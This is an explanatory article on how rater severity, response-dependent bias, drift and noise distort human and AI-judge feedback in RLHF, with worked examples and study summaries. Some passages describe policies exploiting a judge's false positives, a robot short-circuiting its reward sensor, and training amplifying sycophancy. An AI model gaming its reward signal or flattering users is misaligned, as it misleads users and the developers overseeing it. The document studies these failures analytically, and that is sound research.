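# Fixed bias and rater drift as errors in feedback signals

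## Constant bias, drift and noise in ratings

Developers of AI language models depend on ratings. A person, called a *rater*, or an AI model, called a *judge*, scores an answer or picks the better of two. Developers use these ratings to check whether a new version of a model is better than the last one, and to train the model to give more answers of the kinds that rated well.

All ratings contain errors, some of which change over time while others stay constant. A rater's standard can shift over several weeks or within a single afternoon. A *frozen judge*, a model whose weights, prompt and settings stay unchanged, applies the same standard throughout, including any mistakes in it. Whether a frozen judge is safer than a drifting rater depends on how easily people can notice each kind of error, how well statistics can remove it, and how readily training amplifies it.

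### How ratings measure and train a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe for training on human judgments in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Then the first model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model in training is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that produces actions, which in this case are answers.

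*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early, well-documented case in which OpenAI used human ratings both to train models to summarise Reddit posts and to evaluate them. Raters saw two summaries of a post and chose the better one. The team trained a reward model to predict those choices and then trained a policy against the reward model. To evaluate the policy, they asked people to compare its summaries with reference summaries written by humans. People preferred the summaries from a fairly small policy 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human examples.

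During training, though, the policy's feedback came from the reward model, not directly from raters. The reward model applied one standard until the team retrained it on new comparisons. Much of what is called human feedback reaches the policy through a model that stays fixed in this way.

Developers can also use a capable language model instead of raters to make the comparisons, which is called LLM-as-a-judge. The practice began as a cheap way to evaluate chat models, and according to Lambert, many developers then began using the model's verdicts as training data too. In mathematics and programming, the scorer may be a simpler program that compares the final answer with a key or runs the code against tests.

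Many current systems learn by comparing several responses to one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. For each question the policy writes a group of answers (64 in that work) and the reward model scores every one. The algorithm then computes, for answer $i$ with score $r_i$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

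where $G$ is the size of the group. Answers above the group's average become more likely and answers below it become less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the numbers without changing their signs.

Only the comparison within the group counts here, so a scoring error cancels out only if it shifts every score by the same amount. If four answers deserve 40, 50, 60 and 70, their average is 55 and they differ from it by −15, −5, +5 and +15. A judge that takes 10 points off every answer gives 30, 40, 50 and 60, which leaves those differences unchanged. If the judge instead adds 10 points to long answers, and only the third answer is long, the scores become 40, 50, 70 and 70, and the third answer is reinforced as strongly as the best one.

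### The parts of a rating

It helps to write a rating as a sum. If $y$ is the response and $t$ the time at which someone scores it, then

$$\text{rating} = q(y) + s + b(y) + d(t) + \varepsilon$$

that is, true quality, plus a severity offset, plus a response-dependent bias, plus drift, plus noise. The idea is old in educational testing, where statisticians fit many-facet Rasch models, which estimate each examiner's severity alongside each pupil's ability. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) complains that AI evaluation has mostly ignored this tradition and treated observed ratings as direct readings of quality, when they are noisy signs of something hidden, filtered through the rater's behaviour and the difficulty of the item.

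True quality, $q(y)$, is the score the response should get under the criterion the developers choose. Their choice determines what counts as an error in the other terms.

The *severity offset*, $s$, is a constant amount by which a rater or judge scores every response too low or too high. A teacher who takes ten marks off every essay, good or bad, has an offset of −10.

A *response-dependent bias*, $b(y)$, is an error tied to some property of the response other than its quality, as when the teacher gives five extra marks for neat handwriting. In AI judges, the property most often suspected is length. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that their scores rose with the length of the text, both overall and on each separate dimension of quality. Such a correlation may not be entirely bias, since a longer answer may really be better. Stiennon and colleagues found that their trained policies wrote longer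 summaries, and that length accounted for about a third of the gap between their largest policy and its imitation-trained counterpart. But a longer summary can cover more of the post, and they described the choice of how to trade coverage against brevity as arbitrary, so how much of that third was bias depends on the trade-off one picks.

The offset and the response-dependent bias together make up *fixed bias*, which is error from a rule that does not change over time. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, uses a slightly wider category, systematic error, which stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. People can correct such an error once they know it, as JCGM notes, but identifying it is often the hard part.

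*Drift*, $d(t)$, is a change over time in the standard that a rater or judge applies to the same work. If a teacher becomes stricter while grading a pile of exams, an essay near the bottom gets a lower mark than it would have near the top. The engineering equivalent is JCGM's *instrumental drift*, a gradual change in an instrument's readings because the instrument itself has changed. A *version change* is the replacement of the model or prompt behind a judge, which can shift scores abruptly rather than gradually.

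The remaining error is noise, $\varepsilon$. The teacher marks the same essay twice and gives it 62 and then 59, a difference no one could have predicted. JCGM calls this random error and notes that people generally assume it averages to zero.

Because of that assumption, noise is the least worrying term when there is plenty of data. Scoring four times as many answers halves the typical error that noise causes in the average, but a 10-point offset stays at 10 points. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for the variance of a benchmark score given by a panel of AI judges. Every noise term in the formula shrinks as the number of test scenarios grows, while the term for the judges' offsets shrinks only as judges are added. Even adding judges does not correct a bias that the whole panel shares, because Zhu and colleagues measure each judge's offset from the panel's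 average, which already includes that bias.

The sum is a simplification. It assumes that a ten-point difference means the same thing everywhere on the scale, whereas many rating scales only put responses in order. *Accounting for Bias* warns, citing Liddell and Kruschke, that treating ordered grades as evenly spaced numbers distorts comparisons in a way that more data cannot fix. Severity may also differ between weak and strong work, in which case part of the apparent offset belongs in $b(y)$. The sum is still useful for separating the different kinds of error.

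Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, and AI feedback is the reverse. This is a reasonable first guess, but it doesn't cover drift.

### Three weeks of scores

Suppose a team trains a model for three weeks and rates a sample of its answers every Friday on a scale from 0 to 100, with no noise in the ratings. In the first case, the model's true quality rises from 60 to 65 to 70. In the second, its quality stays the same but its answers get longer. None are long in the first week, half are in the second, and all are in the third.

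| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1: true quality** | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Judge that is always 10 points severe | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Rater who grows 5 points stricter each week | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Case 2: true quality** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Judge that adds 10 points to long answers | 60 | 65 | 70 |

The severe judge's scores are all too low, but they show the trend correctly. That is enough if the team only wants to know whether training is working. It is a problem if the team has promised to release the model once it reaches 65, because the model qualifies in week 2 but the judge still gives it only 60 in week 3.

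The rater starts out exactly right and ends up 10 points low. Each week's extra strictness cancels that week's improvement, so the team sees flat ratings and may well abandon a method that was working.

In the second case, the judge applies the same rule throughout, but its average error is 10 points multiplied by the share of long answers, so the error rises from 0 to 5 to 10. The reported scores are 60, 65 and 70, the same as the true quality in the first case. Nobody could tell from these scores alone whether the answers had improved or only grown longer.

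### A fixed rule and a growing error

A judge that never changes has a constant error only if its bias is a pure severity offset, which shifts every rating by the same amount. If the bias depends on the response, the average error depends on which responses the judge rates, and training constantly changes those responses.

The vocabulary of measurement already has this distinction. A note to JCGM's definition of drift excludes changes in the quantity being measured and in any recognised outside influence on the reading, such as room temperature. In the second case, answer length is an outside influence of this kind. The ratings changed because the answers got longer, while the rater stayed the same.

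This matters for the two usual checks on a scorer. An *anchor set* is a fixed collection of items with stored reference scores, which a team rescores at intervals to see whether the standard has moved. The rater who gets stricter each week would score an anchor item worth 60 at 60, then 55, then 50, which reveals the drift. The length-biased judge would give that item the same score every week, because its length doesn't change. A *calibration sample* is a set of items that both the judge and trusted humans score, so that the team can estimate the judge's error and subtract it. A sample drawn in week 1, when there were no long answers, would put the length-biased judge's error at zero, which is correct for that week but 10 points off by week 3.

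Training can cause the rise in the share of long answers, which has so far gone unexplained. In the GRPO example above, a long answer got a bigger push than it deserved. If that happens on prompt after prompt, long answers become more common, which raises the average error further.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives more precise terms for these errors when a judge only accepts or rejects. A *false negative* is a correct or good response that the judge rejects, as when a checker with "1/2" in its answer key rejects "0.5". A *false positive* is a wrong or bad response that the judge accepts. Some of these errors are random, so a policy has nothing to learn from them. Others are triggered by a property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. An *exploitable error* is a false positive triggered by a property that the policy can produce often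 enough for training to reinforce it. A judge might accept any answer in Latin, but this flaw does no harm if the policy never writes Latin.

Gupta and Joshi give a measured example of how much an error rate can change with the responses being checked. A checker that worked without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. Gupta and Joshi add that nobody has yet directly measured how often a policy produces false positives it can exploit during reinforcement learning.

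Developers of training methods have long worried about this. Stiennon and colleagues penalised their policy for moving too far from its starting model, partly to keep its summaries close to the kind the reward model had seen. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise a policy that has since changed, and describes a variant that deliberately gives up the fixed standard by continually retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers.

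### Which scorers are actually fixed

An AI judge can change over time. Most people use one through a company's servers, and the company can replace the model while keeping its name. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, describes hosted judges as mutable instruments, having found that each of five version changes shifted the scores. A provider also withdrew one of the judges during the study. To keep a judge fixed, a team has to pin the exact model version and leave the prompt and settings unchanged. Even then, the judge can give the same essay different marks on different runs if its settings allow randomness. This variation is noise rather than drift, because the judge's rule for scoring hasn't changed.

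Drift is a classical rater effect in educational measurement, but some raters keep the same standard for a long time, even a bad one. A teacher who takes off ten marks may do so for a whole career. Supervision also affects whether raters drift. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked throughout the project how often they agreed with the researchers. On a subset of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Such checks can catch a rater who drifts alone, but would miss a change of standard that raters and researchers made together.

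## What theory predicts for each kind of error

### Progress and drift in one number

If raters and researchers all grow stricter together, the ratings alone cannot show it, however many the team collects. Suppose each week brings enough answers for the noise to average out, and the rater has no response-dependent bias. The average rating in week $t$ is then

$$\text{average rating}_t = Q_t + s + d_t$$

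where $Q_t$ is the average true quality of that week's answers. The flat ratings of 60 in the earlier three-week example came from a model that improved while its rater grew stricter. They would fit equally well a model that stays at 60 under a steady rater, or one that falls from 60 to 50 under a rater who is going soft. Take any history that fits, add 5 points to quality in some week, make the rater 5 points stricter in the same week, and the new history fits just as well. Each week supplies one average and two unknowns.

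More raters help only if their standards don't all shift together. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied a company whose AI agent conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a stricter one joined and took about half of most later batches. The raw scores levelled off, but the two reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the same batches, and after adjusting for that difference, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53.

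The adjustment works because both reviewers within a batch score the same agent. If recordings were assigned without regard to difficulty, any gap between the reviewers' averages must come from a difference in severity. The first reviewer scored every batch, which links the early batches to the late ones. But Zhang and Esposito must also assume that each reviewer's severity stays constant. If both reviewers had become stricter by the same amount, the gap would have stayed at 0.79 and the adjustment would have attributed the whole change to the agent.

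Distinguishing rater drift from a change in the items being rated requires an anchor set, a group of items that stay fixed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proves for AI judges that scores on such items can change only if the judge changes.

### Why a judge's own scores cannot reveal its bias

Rescoring old answers doesn't expose a fixed bias, because the judge gives them the same wrong scores every time. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their set-up, an agent moves among states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent sees only an observed reward, which may differ from the true one in ways that depend on the state. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. The fault doesn't change over time, so if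 we treat states as answers, it is a fixed bias that depends on the response.

An agent's failure can be measured by its *regret*, the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows the true reward function. One theorem is that if every true reward function and every pattern of faults is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

A judge scores answer A at 0.9 and answer B at 0.2. These scores could be correct, or the judge could be turning every true value $x$ into $1 - x$, so that A is really worth 0.1 and B 0.8. The scores are identical in both cases, so no amount of scoring can tell the cases apart. Choosing A loses nothing if the scores are correct and 0.7 if they are inverted, and choosing B does the opposite. Tossing a coin gives the best worst-case result, an expected loss of 0.35 either way.

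A judge that inverts every score is implausible, and Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, since allowing every possible fault removes any connection between observed and true reward. They therefore add assumptions that make the problem easier. Only a few states may be faulty, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have high true reward. Even then, they construct cases with at most two faulty states in which an agent loses almost all the available reward because it doesn't know which states are faulty. Its average regret is $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be faulty, or 0.99 if there are a hundred. This holds both for an agent that takes the observed reward at face value and for one that treats it only as evidence about the true reward.

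A second view of a state's reward helps the agent detect errors. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is faulty. The agent sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second. If it can learn about a state only while standing in it, the true rewards could be (0, 1), or (0, 0) with a fault in the second state, or (1, 1) with a fault in the first. If it can also view each state from the other, and the views from both states give (0, 1), any other answer would require two faults, so (0, 1) must be right.

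Everitt and colleagues generalise this by showing that an agent can learn the true rewards if every state is visible either from a place known to be free of faults or from more than $2q$ places, of which at most $q$ are faulty. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer. For example, if one place may be faulty, each state must be visible from at least three places.

For an AI judge, the fault-free view would be a trusted human who scores the same answers, and the vote would be among a panel of judges that err in different ways. Three judges that all favour long answers don't qualify, because all three views are faulty. The impossibility result applies again whenever every view may be wrong in the same way. Everitt and colleagues also think their cap on the number of faulty views suits broken sensors better than mistaken evaluators. The theorem shows what kind of outside information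 a team needs, but the team has to establish separately whether its trusted humans are reliable.

### When offsets cancel and when they return

Many uses of ratings need only the difference between two scores. If the same scorer rates two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, at the same moment, then, apart from noise,

$$\text{rating}(y_1) - \text{rating}(y_2) = [q(y_1) - q(y_2)] + [b(y_1) - b(y_2)]$$

The severity offset and the drift both cancel out. GRPO removes them in the same way when it subtracts the group's average, which is why the judge that took 10 points off every answer in the earlier example did no harm. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) notes that some variants don't divide by the standard deviation, but they still remove both errors because they subtract the average.

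Pairwise comparisons never record a rater's offset, because a rater who only picks the better summary has no way to express general strictness. For the same reason, comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to an additive constant, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had to recentre their reward models so that the starting policy's average score was zero before they could compare scores across models.

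The protection disappears when a team pools scores from different dates, because pooling can turn drift in severity into a response-dependent bias. Suppose a rater scores 100 answers in week 1 and 100 in week 3, all truly worth 60, and is 10 points stricter in week 3. In week 1, 20 of the answers are long, and in week 3, 80 are. The long answers therefore get 20 scores of 60 and 80 scores of 50, for an average of 52, while the short answers average 58. A reward model trained on these 200 scores without their dates would learn a 6-point penalty for length, although length didn't affect the rater's scores in either week.

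A bias that depends on the response, such as extra points for length, affects every comparison between a long answer and a short one, no matter when the rater scores them. It cancels out only when the two answers are equally long.

The argument holds only if scores can move freely up and down. If the pass mark is 65, an accurate judge passes an answer worth 70 and fails one worth 60. A judge that scores 10 points too low gives them 60 and 50 and fails both, so the policy learns nothing from the pair. The bottom of a scale has a similar effect. If scores can't go below 0, the same judge gives answers worth 15 and 5 scores of 5 and 0, which halves the gap between them.

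Comparisons don't remove drift in a rater's tastes, such as a change from indifference about length to a liking for it. The sum in the previous section gave drift a single value at each date, so it covered only changes in the rater's severity. When tastes change, $b(y)$ itself varies with time, and each comparison carries the bias the rater has that day.

### How training amplifies a bias

A common way to write the aim of training is to maximise

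$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ is the policy before training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. To find the best policy, one differentiates with respect to the probability of each answer, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, and sets the result to zero. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the steps, which lead to

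$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y) \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Every answer starts with its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. (Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of this $\beta$, so in their version a larger value means more optimisation.)

Suppose half of the policy's answers have some feature, such as a friendly opening, that makes them neither better nor worse. The judge adds 0.2 to the scores of these answers, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of a friendly opening rise by a factor of $e^{0.2/0.1} = e^2 \approx 7.4$, from 1:1 to 7.4:1, so the share of answers with one rises from 50% to 88%.

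The table shows the final share for the same bias with other values of $\beta$, and for a feature that starts out rare.

| Price of moving, $\beta$ | Feature starts at 50% | Feature starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 36% |

The rare feature gains less, at least at first. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact expression for the change, and one of its factors is the share of answers with the feature multiplied by the share without it. If the policy never produces a feature, that feature's share stays at zero, as it did for the answers in Latin in the previous section.

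The same multiplication applies when the feature does affect quality. Suppose friendly openings make an answer worse by 0.3. Training with an unbiased judge would cut their share from 50% to 5%. With the bias of 0.2, their share falls only to 27%, so the odds of a friendly opening are again 7.4 times what they would be with an unbiased judge.

Average bias can also mislead. Suppose a judge takes 0.05 off 99 out of every 100 answers that flatter the user, but adds a full point to the remaining one. On average it penalises flattery by about 0.04, so an audit of average scores would find no problem. But at $\beta = 0.1$ the extra point multiplies that one answer's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and flattering answers go from 50% of the total to over 99%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, the direction of the shift depends on the average of the exponentiated scores, where rare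 high scores can outweigh everything else. The ordinary average is reliable only when optimisation is weak.

They also tested the predicted direction of the effect on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each prompt that contained a mistake, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then used the reward model to pick the best of $N$ answers. As $N$ grew, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. This tests selection from a fixed policy, which is a somewhat gentler setting than training.

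A small bias in the labels is enough to produce such gaps. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters whose preferences shift under stress. If a fifth of the labels come from stressed raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain style, the overall preference for that style rises from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the style a reward advantage of 0.12. At $\beta = 0.1$, this advantage raises the style's share of the policy's answers from 50% to 77%. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real preference data.

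### Drift in pooled labels

When a rater's taste drifts, the outcome depends on how the team uses the labels. If the team pools them all to train one reward model, the model learns the rater's average bias. If the bias towards friendly openings alternates between +0.2 and −0.2 from week to week, the average is zero and the share stays at 50%. If the bias slides steadily from 0 to 0.4, the average is 0.2 and the share rises to 88%, as it did with the frozen judge. A slide from 0.4 to 0 also gives 88%, even though the rater ends with no bias.

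So the amount of movement is a poor measure of the harm. The alternating rater changes by 0.4 every week, the sliding rater takes the whole period to change that much, and the frozen judge never changes. What matters is the average direction. (The averages are exact if the labels are scores. If they are pairwise choices, the reward model averages probabilities instead, and the sliding rater's bias comes out at 0.199 rather than 0.2.)

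Cancellation also needs many independent shifts. Suppose each of 1,000 raters independently leans 0.2 one way or the other, with equal probability. The typical leftover bias is then $0.2/\sqrt{1000}$, about 0.006, which moves the share by less than 2 points. But raters often work in clusters that share an employer and a work schedule. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. The typical leftover bias is then 0.029, which moves the share by about 7 points in either direction. The correlation of 0.1 is again an assumption.

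### How far to trust the formula

The formula describes a policy that has fully solved the optimisation problem, but a team may stop a real training run before that point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. They left the penalty out of most of their runs.

Without a penalty, $\beta$ is zero and the formula no longer applies, so the effect of a bias depends on how long training lasts. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, under idealised learning, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly over training. If a bias of 0.2 adds 0.2 to that logarithm per unit of training, the favoured feature's probability rises from 50% to 88% after ten units and to 99.8% after thirty.

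The effect of a bias also depends on the algorithm. GRPO normally divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, this leaves only the sign of the difference between the scores. A bias of 0.01 between two equally good answers then affects the policy update as much as a bias of 0.5.

A policy can also narrow when the judge is unbiased. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a weak KL penalty can make the ideal policy itself concentrate on few answers, even when correct answers all receive the same score.

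A team that cannot locate a bias can still limit the damage by optimising less. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the feature's final share from 88% to 55%. It also cuts the share of a feature that is really worth 0.2 by the same amount, because merit and bias enter the formula in the same way. Everitt and colleagues examine an alternative called quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among all the states that score above some threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are faulty, its average regret is at most about 0.06, under the same favourable assumptions that gave the other agents regret close to 1. The guarantee depends on good states far outnumbering faulty ones, which may not hold for a policy that can easily produce thousands of variations on one exploitable error.

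### When the standard moves back

The formula for the ideal policy depends only on the current feedback signal. If the bias towards friendly openings vanishes halfway through a run, the ideal share returns to 50% at once. The actual policy changes only through training, and online training uses only the answers the policy currently produces.

Suppose an early bias has reduced plain openings to 0.1% of answers. The chance that a group of 64 contains even one is about 6%. In the other 94% of groups, every answer has a friendly opening, so any bonus or penalty the judge now gives friendly openings shifts all 64 scores equally. GRPO subtracts this shift, which protects the policy from offsets but also removes the signal that would correct the early bias.

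The correction is also weak when it arrives. For a simple policy with one adjustable parameter, the average update to that parameter is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the difference in score, where $p$ is the share of friendly openings. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.001 when $p$ is 99.9%, so the same difference in score produces an update about 250 times smaller. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that a single update barely changes a language model's output once the model is very confident.

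Weak updates don't by themselves make an error permanent, because the factor that weakens them also slows the policy's move into the error. Suppose friendly openings make answers 0.1 worse, but an early bias of 0.2 gives them a net advantage of 0.1. When the bias disappears, they have a net disadvantage of 0.1, so on average the policy retraces its path and takes as long to return as it took to leave. If the bias lasted for three-quarters of the run, too little time remains for a full return. If the feature doesn't affect quality, feedback from an unbiased judge doesn't push the policy back, though a KL penalty would.

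Chance can make the error permanent, depending on how fast the favoured action's probability approaches 1, a rate that *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) analyses. Suppose a policy gives one answer per step. If the chance of a plain opening at step $t$ is $1/t$, the chance of seeing none from step 2 to step $T$ is $1/T$, which shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, so plain openings are certain to come back eventually. If the chance falls as $1/t^2$, the probability of never seeing one again after step 1 is exactly one half. An algorithm that commits quickly to what worked early may therefore never produce the answers that would reveal a change in the standard.

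Two remedies work against this. The first is a KL penalty, which rewards the policy for returning towards its starting point. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting share of 50%, a plain opening that has fallen to 0.1% earns a bonus of about 0.6. But if the penalty is part of the score, the policy gets that bonus only when an answer has a plain opening. The second remedy, which *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) recommends, is to draw the training answers from a different policy that keeps every option reasonably likely. If each answer had a 5% chance of a plain opening, 96% of groups of 64 would contain at least one.

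Some evidence suggests that large language models lose their alternatives in this way. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a winner-take-all pattern in training on problems with checkable answers, in which solutions that were already likely displace other correct ones, and problems with low success rates supply less and less of the learning signal. Because the standard stayed the same throughout that work, it supports the claim that alternatives vanish but leaves open whether a policy recovers once the standard moves back. The theory can't settle that either, because its results concern small sets of separate actions. In a language model, training on one prompt changes the answers to others, which could make a lost alternative more likely again or even less likely. Answering the question requires experiments that change the preferences during training.

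Lock-in makes the order of events matter in online training, because a bias that starts high can remove the alternatives before the rater's standard recovers. In pooled labels, by contrast, a bias that falls from 0.4 to 0 does the same harm as one that rises from 0 to 0.4. A frozen judge's standard doesn't drift, but repairing its bias in the middle of a run can come too late for the same reason, since the repaired judge can only score the answers that the policy still gives.

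## Studies that follow human raters over time

The theory so far assumes that raters' standards drift. Most of the evidence on how far they move comes from educational testing, where the same examiners may score essays for days, months or years.

### Kinds of drift

Researchers who study examiners use "drift" to mean several things. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguished between a rater's gradual departure from the agreed criteria within one scoring session, such as growing harsher over an afternoon, and differences between sessions, such as coming back harsher after a weekend.

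Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, sorted drift by what changes. Raters can grow stricter, which helps candidates rated early (primacy), or more lenient, which helps those rated late (recency). They can also change how they use the scale, crowding their scores into the middle or pushing them towards the ends. Their accuracy can improve with practice or decline with fatigue.

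Only primacy and recency fit the single drift term $d(t)$ used so far. A rater who starts giving more scores near the middle of the scale lowers the scores of good essays and raises those of bad ones, so the error depends on the essay as well as on when it was scored. Fatigue mostly increases the noise.

Wolfe and colleagues simulated ratings with known drift to test whether statistics from a Rasch model could identify the drifting raters. The statistics worked for at least moderate changes in severity and in use of the scale. For practice and fatigue, they identified more than half of the affected raters only when the effect was very large. This makes sense because a tired rater scores some essays too high and others too low, so the average score hardly changes. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, notes the criticism that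 each of these simulations contained only one pattern of drift, while a real pool of raters may show several at once.

Studies of real examiners have found drift. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American secondary school students take for university credit. Some raters' accuracy changed significantly during scoring, and other raters changed how they used the scale. Park describes a similar result from Congdon and McQueen, who followed 16 raters as they scored the work of 8,285 primary school pupils over seven days and found that individual raters' severity varied from day to day. However, a statistically significant change can still be small.

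### Ten raters over four days

To measure the size of the change, a Rasch model needs a separate severity for each rater in each period. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, offers a model of this kind along with estimates for individual raters. If $P_m$ is the probability that rater $r$ gives writer $j$ the score $m$ on day $t$, then

$$\ln \frac{P_m}{P_{m-1}} = 1.7\,(\theta_j - \beta_{rt} - d_{rm})$$

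Here $\theta_j$ is the writer's ability, $\beta_{rt}$ is the rater's severity that day, and $d_{rm}$ describes how reluctant this rater is to move up from score $m-1$ to score $m$. The 1.7 is a conventional scaling constant. Ability and severity are on the same scale, where ability has a standard deviation of 1.

Earlier models of this type estimated each day's severity separately, as if a rater's Monday gave no information about Tuesday. Uto treats severity as a Markov chain, in which each day's value depends on the value the day before:

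$$\beta_{rt} \sim N(\beta_{r,t-1},\, \sigma_r)$$

The standard deviation $\sigma_r$ is small for a steady rater and large for one who drifts. Using the previous day's value helps because there are few scores from each day. In Uto's simulations, the typical error in estimated severity fell from 0.24 to 0.17 when every rater scored every essay, and from 0.40 to 0.28 when only two raters scored each essay.

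Uto then had ten raters score essays by 134 Japanese university students on a five-point scale. Each rater scored a quarter of the essays on each of four days, in an order randomised separately for each rater. Five more raters scored the same essays but were told to do so in specific biased ways. One became stricter every day, another became more lenient every day, and a third alternated between the two. The other two favoured certain scores, one using mainly 2, 3 and 4, the other mainly 1, 3 and 5.

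The table gives the estimated severities for some of them. Higher numbers mean stricter scoring.

| Rater | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, most lenient on average | −0.94 | −0.97 | −1.00 | −0.98 |
| Ordinary, strictest on average | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary, steadiest | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 |
| Ordinary, moved second most | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
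| Ordinary, moved most | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 |
| Instruction: stricter each day | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Instruction: more lenient each day | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| Instruction: alternate | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 |
| Instruction: use mainly 1, 3 and 5 | −0.24 | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.36 |

Eight of the ten ordinary raters varied by 0.20 or less between their strictest and most lenient days, and the other two varied by 0.46 and 0.58. The averages of the strictest and most lenient raters were 1.28 apart, which is more than a standard deviation of student ability. Which rater scored a student's essay therefore usually mattered far more than the day it was scored.

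Under the formula, if two raters treat the steps between scores alike, a severity gap of 1.28 multiplies the odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores by $e^{1.7 \times 1.28}$, or about 9. A gap of 0.20 multiplies them by 1.4.

Some of this steadiness comes from the model, which assumes in advance how much raters usually drift. With only about 34 essays per rater per day, that assumption affects the estimates. In Uto's simulations, a strong assumption of stability smoothed out real changes, while a weak one made steady raters look erratic. Uto used a setting in between, which fitted the real scores best on two standard criteria. The model still found a change of 1.51 in the rater told to get stricter, so it would have detected drift of that size in the ordinary raters, but it may have missed smaller changes.

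One of the two raters with favourite scores used mainly 2, 3 and 4, and so gave good and bad essays scores that were too close together on all four days. This rater also had the lowest drift parameter of all fifteen, 0.09, and would look excellent to anyone checking only for changes in severity.

### Months and years

The study of the interviewing agent in the previous section required the assumption that each reviewer's severity stayed constant from March to August. Four days of essay ratings can't show that severity stays constant for that long, and the longer studies give mixed results.

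Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, tested the assumption that a rater's severity stays fixed, using the clinical skills exam for American medical licences. They estimated how severe each rater was and used those estimates to adjust later scores. According to Park's summary, the adjustment improved scores within one or two months, but after five or six months it was ineffective or made them worse. An old correction can do harm because it adjusts for an offset that the rater may no longer have. If a rater was 10 points too strict in January and is accurate by June, adding 10 points in June makes the scores 10 points too high.

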